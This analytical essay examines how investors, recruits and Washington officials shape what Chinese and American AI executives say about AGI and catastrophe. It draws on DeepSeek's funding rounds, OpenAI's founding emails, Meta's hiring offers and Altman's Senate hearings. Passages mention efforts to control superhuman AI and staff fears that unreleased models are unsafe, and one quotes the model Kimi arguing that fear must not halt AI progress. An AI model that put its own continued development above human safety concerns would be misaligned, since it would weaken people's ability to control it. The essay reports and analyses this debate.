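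A weakness of the comparison is that Zhipu wrote the prospectus after state funds had already invested, and wrote it for new buyers in Hong Kong, many of them private or foreign. Zhipu may have pitched itself quite differently to city officials a few years earlier. If so, the officials at least didn't make it repeat that pitch in the prospectus.

Investors don't seem to have valued Zhipu less because of who owns it, either. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put Zhipu's value in mid-June at $95 billion and MiniMax's at $17.7 billion. Both share prices later fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell. It is hard to infer much from either movement about how investors respond to AGI talk, since both companies were promising AGI throughout.

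### Alibaba's superintelligence speech

On September 24, 2025, at Alibaba's annual cloud computing conference in Hangzhou, Eddie Wu gave the boldest speech about superintelligence by the head of a large Chinese company. He said that AGI was now certain to arrive but would be only the beginning, and that the real goal was superintelligence. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and overtakes them. He expected superintelligence to help with medicine, new materials, clean energy and even interstellar travel.

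Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose about 9% that day, to their highest price in almost four years. The rise does not necessarily mean that Chinese investors reward talk of superintelligence.

But Wu also said that Alibaba would spend more on AI infrastructure than the 380 billion yuan it had committed over three years, and the company announced its largest model so far and a partnership with Nvidia. The extra spending was more obviously news than the AGI goal. Wu had been telling investors since the start of the year that Alibaba was pursuing AGI, so a more ambitious version of that goal can't have surprised them much. From the larger budget, they learned that he expected customers to want more computing power, which Alibaba's cloud business sells.

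Wu's speech was also his explanation for the budget, so the two aren't completely separate. A company that plans to spend hundreds of billions of yuan has to give shareholders some reason to think that demand will keep growing, and a three-stage road to ASI is one. Superintelligence talk didn't prevent the rise, but we can't tell from one day's trading how much it added, if anything.

Wu could also afford to be bold, because no investor can make him buy back shares if ASI is late.

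### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek is a better test because it went from no outside investors to a large group of state investors within a few months, and what its founder told investors beforehand is on record.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | over 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | about 400 billion yuan | about 615.5 billion yuan |
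| Share of the round from state investors | about 2% | about 27% |
| National AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| The battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

Liang led DeepSeek's June round himself with about 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). People had earlier speculated that a state semiconductor fund would lead it. His investment is evidence that he believes in DeepSeek's prospects, since a founder who privately doubted them would have been better off letting others pay. He was also buying control, but control is worth that much only to someone who expects a lot from the company.

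The terms for everyone else were close to the opposite of a redemption clause, the founder's usual promise to let investors cash out by a deadline. Most investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and agree not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner.

The national AI fund was the only exception. It kept its vote, which Tencent could not do even though it invested ten times as much. But the fund's 1 billion yuan bought only about a quarter of one per cent of the company, so it couldn't outvote Liang. The state could get special treatment from DeepSeek, but this doesn't show that it used that treatment to change what Liang said.

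In June, the fund's 1 billion yuan was also more or less all of the state money, which made up 2% of the 50 billion yuan total. By October state investors were providing about 28 billion yuan, but the national fund's contribution hadn't grown. The new money came from state-owned companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the broker Citic Securities, which invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan each. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* says the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

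Even after the October investment, the state owned little of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found in company records that the investors' joint vehicle held 17.3% of the company. If state investors own 27% of the vehicle, they hold about 4.7% of DeepSeek through it. The national fund's stake from June brings the state's total to about 5%.

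Liang made his pitch to investors in May, before either round closed. He talked a great deal about restraint (克制), by which he meant restraint about products and profits. The more restrained DeepSeek was, he said, the more likely it was to achieve AGI. He said that anyone who had come to him in the past three years to discuss product lines or ways to make money would have been wasting time, because nobody could foresee what AI would be able to do. 李 and 温 also report him saying that DeepSeek would not turn fully to commerce for a very long time.

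He told the investors that he could double DeepSeek's prices without customers using the models much less, but had chosen not to. DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months.

If state investors want near-term products, Liang's pitch was badly suited to them. In elsewhere's collection of his remarks, Liang says AI agents for finance and medicine are a low priority compared with general ones, although the government wants AI used in hospitals and banks. He also says DeepSeek builds its models mainly to be useful to its own researchers, because that is the fastest way to AGI. One of Jiang's sources recalled Liang saying repeatedly that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

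He gave investors some reason to expect a return. He had no doubt AGI would be enormously valuable. He also thought annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research, according to the transcript that the Chinese news site Huxiu published. But he presented revenue as something DeepSeek would earn on the way to AGI.

State investors put in far more money after the pitch than before it, so this can't have put them off much. The October investors almost certainly knew Liang's views, because the news site's transcript had been circulating since July.

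It is harder to say whether he changed his message to suit them. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reported in July that DeepSeek had promised prospective investors in the new round that it would put research breakthroughs first, keep releasing its models openly and not hurry to make money. Those promises sound just like the May pitch, but the article mistakenly places the May meeting in the second round, so it may not be fully independent evidence of what DeepSeek was saying in July. No comparable record has emerged of what Liang told investors in the autumn, and DeepSeek had not disclosed the size of the round by November 20.

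So there is no sign that his language changed, but there is little of it to examine. 林 reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market in 2027, which would require it to publish a prospectus. That document may provide better evidence. If it is mostly about factories and hospitals, the state-investor explanation will look stronger.

Graylin thinks DeepSeek's valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will support it. On that view, a state-owned company would have wanted shares in DeepSeek whatever Liang said about AGI, and private investors would have valued the state's presence as a kind of insurance. That possibility makes the October round weaker evidence that state investors like AGI talk, though it is still good evidence that they tolerate it.

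It is also a better test of rich state-owned companies than of city funds. China Mobile can lose a few billion yuan on DeepSeek without much trouble, whereas a city official who backs an unknown start-up may worry about losing 20 million. State money could be holding back AGI projects at small companies too obscure for anyone to have studied. If so, it would be influencing which founders get to run a leading lab, and the current heads would be the ones it didn't hold back.

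State money is weakest as an explanation for why Chinese executives seldom warn of catastrophe. Before 2026 DeepSeek had no state investors, yet Liang, who already called AGI the destination, wasn't known for warning about it. Moonshot depends on private investors, and its founder doesn't give warnings like Amodei's either. At Zhipu, which has many state shareholders, Tang Jie has talked about the problem of controlling AI that is smarter than people. The warnings are about equally rare whoever owns the company, so state shareholding can't be the main reason they are rare. The government could still discourage them as a regulator, because it regulates all of these companies, including those it doesn't own shares in.

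### Cautious private money, scarce chips and customers who won't pay

In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a different explanation for Chinese caution at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference organised by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. He said Americans have a very strong appetite for risk. His example was early electric cars, which plenty of wealthy Americans invested in despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents. He believed wealthy people in China would not have invested because, in ChinaTalk's translation, "they prefer safe things".

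Lin was talking about rich individuals. If he is right, private Chinese investors are cautious too, and replacing every state fund with a private one wouldn't make China much more like California. But his evidence was a single anecdote about cars. China later built the world's largest electric car industry, with a lot of help from the state. He also thought Chinese attitudes to risk were improving.

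Tencent's Yao Shunyu saw the same caution among researchers. He said Chinese teams are confident that they can reproduce a method within months once somebody has proved it works, but that fewer people want to work on problems like continual learning, which nobody knows can be solved. He blamed the economy, the business environment and the culture, and didn't single out the state.

Lin's other explanation was computing power. He estimated that American companies have ten to a hundred times as much, and said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models. Alibaba used most of its computing power to serve existing customers. Liang told his investors something similar. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had.

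DeepSeek's new money would buy far fewer chips in China than in most other countries. During the four months of the second round, the Chinese price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times what a similar server costs in most countries. If DeepSeek spent all 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 56,000 chips at the earlier price and 44,000 at the later one, compared with over 220,000 in most other countries. The rising price and the fear that an AI bubble might burst were two reasons DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the round.

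The shortage of chips is a good explanation for why Chinese executives give vague timelines. If an executive says that her lab will build AGI in two years, investors will ask how it can do that with a tenth of its rivals' computing power. She also can't be sure how many chips she will be allowed to buy. Liang, who expected a singularity but gave no year for it, was in this position.

Chip shortages don't explain why an executive would avoid AGI as a goal, since Liang had few chips and talked about it constantly. They don't explain the lack of warnings very well either. A lab that is behind may feel that preventing a catastrophe is up to other labs, and it has little to gain from a slowdown that would keep it behind for longer. But Amodei was working on AI's dangers years before Anthropic existed, so people can worry about those dangers without having a large supply of chips.

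Some people in Chinese labs told Graylin that the shortage of computing power does affect safety work, because it leaves labs with less to spare for testing and makes them more likely to cut corners. They were arguing for access to American chips, so they had a reason to say this. Even if they're right, the shortage would explain why labs do less safety research, but executives don't need computing power to warn about a danger.

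Commercial pressure better explains why Chinese executives talk about products. Chatbots and other text models earn little in China, according to Graylin, and Chinese labs increasingly depend on foreign customers. Yao said that American businesses are more willing to pay for software, so many Chinese teams go abroad. A lab that struggles to get paid has to spend much of its time telling customers what its models can do for them this year.

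The differences between Chinese companies fit this fairly well. Liang was funded by a hedge fund, then by investors without votes, and could tell everyone that products were a distraction. Lin had to serve Alibaba's cloud customers, and at the conference he talked about models that phone makers had asked for and about adding support for Urdu because users in Pakistan kept requesting it. Zhipu also needs customers, and Tang talks about both AGI and products, describing AGI as a long-term investment and then moving on to how well the latest model writes code. These are only a few companies, and Liang may simply be more single-minded than the others, but the amount of product talk seems to depend more on whether a company has to find customers than on whether it has state shareholders.

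Commercial pressure alone can't explain the missing warnings, because Anthropic and OpenAI have customers too. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot did bring up fear at the same conference. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, about why people should keep developing AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

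## What researchers want to hear in each country

University conferences like the one where Yang quoted Kimi on fear are also good places to recruit. Executives who speak at them know that students and other companies' researchers are listening. A remark that doesn't appeal to investors may persuade a listener to apply for a job.

### Why a few hundred people matter

Few people know how to build a frontier model. In early 2024, Efrati estimated in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* that they would barely fit on the bleachers of a high school gym and that they earned millions of dollars a year. More people have learned since, but top salaries have also risen, so labs evidently still want more of them than they can find.

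Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing power, and one of its researchers finds a way to train equally good models with 2% less. This saves the lab $200 million a year, so a $30 million salary for her would be cheap. A rival could offer her that much for the same reason. If she likes her current lab's purpose enough to stay for $20 million, the lab saves $10 million a year, or $2 billion a year for 200 researchers like her.

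Now suppose the chief executive gives a speech that halves the value these people put on working there. She has to pay them another $1 billion a year or lose some of them, even if the speech was meant for senators.

Scientists accept less money for work they prefer. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had several job offers at once. Among each biologist's offers, those from employers who let their scientists publish tended to pay less.

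A mission also costs less than raises, because a lab can use the same one to motivate every employee but has to pay for each raise separately. The mission matters more as salaries rise, since another $10 million changes little for a researcher who already has $50 million. But she can also afford to resign, and unlike most investors, she sits in meetings where she can see whether the lab acts on its mission.

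### OpenAI's founding emails

The best evidence of what executives thought researchers wanted to hear comes from emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They aren't a fair sample, because each side released the ones that embarrassed the other, but the people who wrote them didn't expect the public to read them.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He thought a new project could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get startup-like pay if the project worked.

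That November he proposed that OpenAI's board should have to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He wanted to mention this rule in researchers' employment contracts, perhaps to reassure recruits or just to bind them to it, according to the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, December 2024).

Two days later, Musk suggested writing the launch announcement to win over the general public, with a link to a longer, more technical version for recruiting. He also wanted to announce a much bigger sum than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless", as OpenAI (2024) quoted in an earlier post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. He was deliberately tailoring the message to each audience, though the two versions needn't have contradicted each other.

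The most quoted email is from January 2, 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, had read an article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. He thought publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computing power build an unsafe AI, so he wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. For now, he added, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The text is on the website Internal Tech Emails.

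When OpenAI quoted this email in the main text of its March 2024 post, it stopped just before the words about recruitment. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* quotes the full sentence and concludes that openness was mostly a recruiting tactic. That goes a bit far, because Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI should keep sharing for the time being, and its founders could have had other reasons for sharing in the first place. But he privately expected to drop a public commitment once it no longer helped with hiring, which is a clearer case of tailoring than anything investors are known to have prompted.

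However, the message tailored to recruits was about openness. Sutskever expressed his concern about dangerous AI in the private part of the exchange, where he had no recruit to impress. This is some evidence that OpenAI's founders believed in the danger and attracted staff by other means.

Results could attract staff too. In February 2016, Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Sutskever answered that AI still lacked key ideas and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". By July 2017, OpenAI's progress was limited by the number of smart people trying out ideas.

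OpenAI's founders used money as well as the mission to attract researchers. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new recruits, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that the raise would be a good signal. Musk had already competed with Hassabis for Sutskever, who changed his mind several times. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk later called this one of his toughest recruiting battles and "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful".

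Researchers also checked whether their leaders meant what they said about AGI. In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, which an investor who expected him to make AGI profitable wouldn't have needed to ask. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covers the email.

### Missionaries and mercenaries

Zuckerberg has said that he talks about AGI partly with researchers in mind. In January 2024, he told The Verge, a technology news site, that Meta had to build general intelligence to make the products it wanted. He said it was important to convey this because "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems".

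This is unusually good evidence because Meta didn't have to attract venture investors. The message could still have helped explain Meta's large chip purchases to shareholders, but he didn't give that as his reason.

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg backed the ambition with money. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that Meta had offered only a few senior people anything like that. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher turned down about $125 million over four years, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg.

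Even with offers like these, Zuckerberg told staff that superintelligence was coming into sight, and he published a letter about it a month later. He also said recruits asked for as few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Access to chips is part of the mission for researchers, because they can't test their ideas without them.

After several OpenAI researchers left for Meta, Altman told staff in a message obtained by WIRED that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and predicted that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems. In the same message he said that OpenAI's shares had much more room to rise than Meta's and that the company was reviewing pay for its whole research organisation, so he evidently didn't expect a sense of mission alone to outweigh $100 million.

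Amodei refused to match Meta's individual offers. He argued that it would be unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that employee's name. Anthropic still makes candidates a standard, non-negotiable offer, according to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026).

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data. In its 2025 talent report, the firm estimated that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction.

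Anthropic's lead in retention fits the idea that a safety mission keeps people, but DeepMind did almost as well while talking much less about danger. DeepMind's contracts also barred some British staff from joining a competitor for months, which would raise its retention figure. Anthropic's shares were rising fast, and employees who left early gave up their unvested shares. The figures predate Meta's hiring spree, so they don't show how many people would have turned down its offers. At least two researchers returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining Meta, which suggests that money wasn't the deciding factor for everyone.

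### Danger as a job advertisement

Telling researchers that the work might kill everyone helps a lab recruit them only if they also accept that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that it would be better if this lab did. Otherwise, those who believe the warning have an obvious reason to do something else.

Altman's 2015 email to Musk contained both steps. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the same reasoning there, saying that people at the company understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This may be why American executives so often combine talk of risk with talk of a race, since the risk alone would give recruits a reason not to apply.

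OpenAI made its clearest appeal to researchers concerned about safety in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The announcement warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, invited machine-learning researchers to join, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to work for Anthropic. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

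Anthropic's safety message was easier to believe because its seven founders had left OpenAI mainly over safety. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). It had a safety team before it had a product. People who were already worried about AI safety created the company and its message, which then attracted others.

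Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees, and it is harder to know why each of them joined. Axios reported in August that Amodei had questioned whether newer staff were joining for the right reasons. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares went to zero. Another wrote anonymously online that they had honestly said they wouldn't be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this answer.

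The question is a poor test of sincerity, since anyone who wants the shares has a reason to say they don't matter. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and a coach can teach them the right answer. The standard pay offer is a better test, because a candidate who cares only about money may be able to get more elsewhere. That test became weaker as Anthropic's shares rose in value. Fore (2026) described company leaders' concern about money and mission shortly before the listing, when many employees stood to become very rich.

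Amodei puts a lot of effort into this audience. He says he spends nearly 40% of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good (Founded, *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*). He also says he can be "unfiltered" with staff, and contrasts this with the "defensive communication that often is necessary in public" (Fortune, 2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Employees can also punish a lab, and not always for the sake of safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. They had a financial interest in his return, because employees were due to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

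Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety on September 8, 2026, and left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had joined for its safety reputation, according to State of AI. He wrote on X that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand competitive pressure, but didn't call it fake.

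Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up the first shares he would have received after six, according to Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still had equity in OpenAI, but a public panic about AI would be more likely to reduce its value than raise it. Anthony Ha, an editor at the technology news site TechCrunch, thought this career sacrifice set Coxon apart from executives who issue warnings but keep their jobs, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

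Coxon wrote that executives choose words for the press that "sound sensible" and express fear in private, whereas critics of the labs think executives exaggerate the danger in public. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

If they are right, executives aren't faking their fear for investors. But employees hear them too, and a worried researcher may be more willing to stay if her chief executive also seems worried. The fear executives express in private could be sincere, useful for keeping staff, or both.

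Evan Hubinger's reply, which caused the stir on Wall Street, did more to make Coxon's account believable than anything Coxon wrote. Hubinger gave his 10% estimate, admitted that Anthropic had no plan, and confirmed that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He also considered the risk from current models low and worried mainly about future systems that could improve themselves, but most headlines left this out.

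An alignment lead who says this weeks before his employer sells shares is taking a risk. But Anthropic would have found it awkward to discipline him after telling recruits that it wanted people who put safety first. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) thinks such confirmations are why Coxon's first post reached 169 million views in five days, compared with 6 million for Leike's resignation.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, within a week of Coxon's resignation, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. Coxon may have made Amodei's language stronger or affected when he published, but he can't have been the origin of the message. Amodei had been writing about the danger for years, and Altman and other OpenAI leaders had given their own warnings days before Coxon left.

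Amodei also agreed to less than Coxon had asked for. Coxon thought the solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. paddo complains that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. That was fair in September, but Anthropic later delayed a training run.

### What employees told Axios in November

By late November, the fear had spread well beyond a few named people. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks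 were, and researchers feared executives would put profits first.

Two dozen sources are too few to show what most of the thousands of people at these companies think, and people who are afraid have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the complaint is revealing because it targets some of the executives who warn the most. Employees were judging them by what they did with the models, not just by their speeches.

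In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Within a week, Amodei announced the training delay and OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence. The executives may have been responding to their staff, or the same models may have alarmed both executives and staff. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is right.

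Anthropic has lost some of the goodwill its warnings earned. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its San Francisco office. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". When a lab recruits people who worry about AI, they can judge it by its own warnings, and some will decide that it has failed to act on them.

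Talking about risk therefore seems both to attract safety-minded staff and to result from their presence. The founders' worries came first, Coxon joined because of the reputation they had built, and Hubinger then stated the warning more bluntly than executives had. The message was loudest in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was at its largest, though it should have faded as the company hired thousands of ordinary engineers if it simply reflected the average employee's views. This could be because senior researchers have more influence than the average employee, or because the models had become more frightening.

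### Hard problems at DeepSeek

Liang gave two long interviews to the Chinese technology news site 36Kr before DeepSeek was famous. In 2023, he said DeepSeek's core technical staff were mostly new graduates or people a year or two out of university. He thought experience mattered for short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion mattered more for long-term ones.

In the 2024 interview, he said the strongest attraction for top talent was the chance to solve the world's hardest problems. He thought China underestimated its best researchers because so few companies did fundamental research. Many of the people he hired cared far more about doing research than about money. They could also use the company's chips without asking for approval, which made his offer of such problems more believable.

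Liang had no outside investors at the time and little interest in selling products, so recruits are a more likely audience for his talk of AGI than investors, as they were for Zuckerberg's in 2024. He may also have meant what he said. That is compatible with recruiting, since a founder who wants to solve the hardest problem in his field has no reason to hide that from people who want to work on it.

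Liang told 36Kr that releasing models was more of a cultural act than a commercial one, that engineers feel proud when others build on their work, and that this makes a company attractive to them. He treated openness as a lasting advantage. Sutskever talked about it in much the same way, but in private, and he expected openness to end. By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was still promising to release its models openly.

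DeepSeek's success led other companies to try to hire its staff. Luo Fuli, who had worked on one of its important early models, joined the phone and car maker Xiaomi. When she announced the move in November 2025, she wrote that her new team was going all out to build the AGI they had in mind.

This competition gave Liang a reason to want outside investors. Their investment puts a price on DeepSeek's shares, which makes it easier to show an engineer with an offer from Tencent or ByteDance what her shares are worth. His message at the May meeting, that he would achieve AGI if the team stayed together, would also have appealed to the team.

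### Other Chinese recruiters

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tells potential recruits that its Seed research team is looking for new approaches to general intelligence and pursuing the upper limit of intelligence. In early 2025 it set up a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research, and Chinese media reported that its researchers would have their own computing power and longer periods between performance reviews. Those terms matter more than the slogan, because a researcher who is reviewed every six months can't spend two years on an idea that will probably fail.

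Moonshot describes its purpose as finding the best way to turn energy into intelligence, which is a research goal rather than a product pitch. Tencent has relied more on the reputation of Yao Shunyu, whom it recruited from OpenAI. In January he told the Beijing conference that too few Chinese researchers would take on problems that might have no solution. He would need to hire researchers willing to do so.

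Chinese labs have trouble delivering on such promises because serving customers takes up 80–90% of their scarce computing power, according to Stellar Moments' *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation* (2026). Lin Junyang said at the same conference that American labs, by contrast, can train ten useless models to find an eleventh that changes everything. A graduate who joins a Chinese lab to work on AGI may end up adapting an older model for clients.

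Zhang Bo, a senior computer scientist, also appealed directly to talented students at the conference. He said he used to discourage his best students from starting companies but now thought the most capable should. He also questioned whether machines should align with humans at all, since people are often greedy and deceptive. He worried about ethics and governance, but he didn't ask students to join a company to prevent a catastrophe.

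### The AGI "faith gap"

Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, is more sceptical. In *Topology of "China AI"* (2025), she thinks that few people in China genuinely believe in AGI, by which she means superintelligence, and that founders probably use the term because it brings them prestige and subsidies. She says that believing in AGI has become a kind of tribal membership in Silicon Valley, and gives Zuckerberg's recruiting as an example. People in China, she says, are more likely to ask whether a product can ship and make money.

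Her source, H, an anonymous engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, agreed completely. Liang was the only person in the industry he could name as genuinely committed to AGI. As evidence, H cited Liang's specific technical theory that AGI must be "sparse" like the brain, using only a small part of itself at a time, and said that DeepSeek's designs consistently follow from it.

This is a conversation between two people, and Wang's definition of AGI makes the gap look larger. Someone who expects AI to do most office work but doubts that it will go far beyond human ability would believe in AGI as it is usually defined, but not as she defines it. Yang's statement that AGI is the only meaningful thing to do for ten years also sounds like belief, though H might call it advertising.

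Mentioning AGI in recruiting can make sense for Chinese companies even if believers are as rare as H says, because a lab doesn't need to appeal to the average engineer. It is looking for perhaps a hundred exceptional people, who may be much more idealistic than their colleagues. Researchers who don't believe in superintelligence may still be drawn to the kind of job that AGI language implies, such as one with more freedom and fewer customers. Talk of AGI can therefore help labs recruit in both countries, although it probably attracts more believers in America.

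Chinese labs have much less to gain from talking about AI's dangers when they recruit. American labs tell researchers that it is better for their lab to get there first, which is less persuasive from a lab that doesn't expect to. On the Beijing panel, Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic. Yao thought the chance was quite high, so some researchers might still find the argument plausible. But a worried researcher who wants to be where superintelligence first appears has good reason to prefer San Francisco.

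She would also find fewer colleagues in a Chinese lab who share her worry, and a recruiter there has fewer such people to attract. Some people do worry, though. H reads LessWrong, an American forum where people have discussed AI catastrophe for years, and says practitioners now have "AI doom anxiety".

Chinese employees also have fewer chances to correct their bosses in public. H says that well-known figures in Chinese AI live in "insulated comfort bubbles", where neither companies nor local governments challenge them. On X, by contrast, anyone who makes a claim about AI can expect someone to contradict it. Coxon's resignation had such an effect because colleagues confirmed his account there within a day. A Chinese researcher who loses confidence in her lab can leave for a competitor, as Luo did, but her departure is less likely to turn into a public argument about safety.

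Labs in the two countries recruit partly from the same pool of researchers, so a message meant for one audience can drive away researchers from the other country. In 2025 Yao Shunyu, a physicist whose name is spelled the same in English as that of Tencent's chief AI scientist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. He attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an adversarial nation. He believed most of his colleagues also disagreed with that description.

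## What Washington rewards, and whether risk talk is a bid for favourable rules

Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation was part of the reason one of its researchers left, but many people in Washington would agree with it. American labs want officials there to buy their models, help them get electricity for data centres, and either leave them unregulated or regulate their competitors just as heavily.

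Critics say that executives warn of catastrophe to get favours like these. The change of government in January 2025 helps to test that claim, because the same executives then had to talk to officials who wanted to hear something different.

### Altman's two Senate hearings

Altman first testified to the Senate on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold, The Washington Times (2023) reported. When a senator asked each witness for two or three reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful AI projects.

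The senators liked the idea of a new federal agency for AI. The law firm Pillsbury listed Democrats and a Republican, Lindsey Graham, among those who supported it.

Altman returned to Congress on May 8, 2025, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) said the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could help America dominate. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

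Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", according to Coconote's automatic transcript. Altman said it would be disastrous. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he also said he didn't think the industry needed the government's standards institute to set AI standards, though it could be helpful. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

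Altman (2025) dropped his call for licences but still talked about AGI. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, he told the committee that OpenAI's mission was to make AGI benefit everyone, and defined AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

Altman's two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because licensing only the most powerful models would be lighter than the process Cruz described. But AI was far more capable in 2025 than in 2023, so an executive who wanted licences above a capability threshold had more reason to want them the second time.

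Mowshowitz's main guess in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* is that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". The competition had also changed since 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead and a licence might have slowed down everyone behind it. By May 2025 OpenAI had several close rivals, and DeepSeek had shown that one of them could be Chinese. Altman may also have changed his mind about what good regulation looks like, though the timing would have been very convenient for his business.

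OpenAI had made the same turn in writing two months before the hearing, when it sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan in March 2025. It warned that America's lead over China was narrowing, and asked for protection from state AI laws, continued freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and government help with infrastructure. It wanted people to have the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI", and named autocratic governments and layers of laws and bureaucracy as the two threats to that freedom, but not AI itself.

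Amodei changed his message less than Altman did. In July 2023 he told the same Senate subcommittee that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and he was still asking for rules after Trump returned to office. If officials' preferences determined what executives say, his message should have changed as much as Altman's.

### Three versions of the accusation

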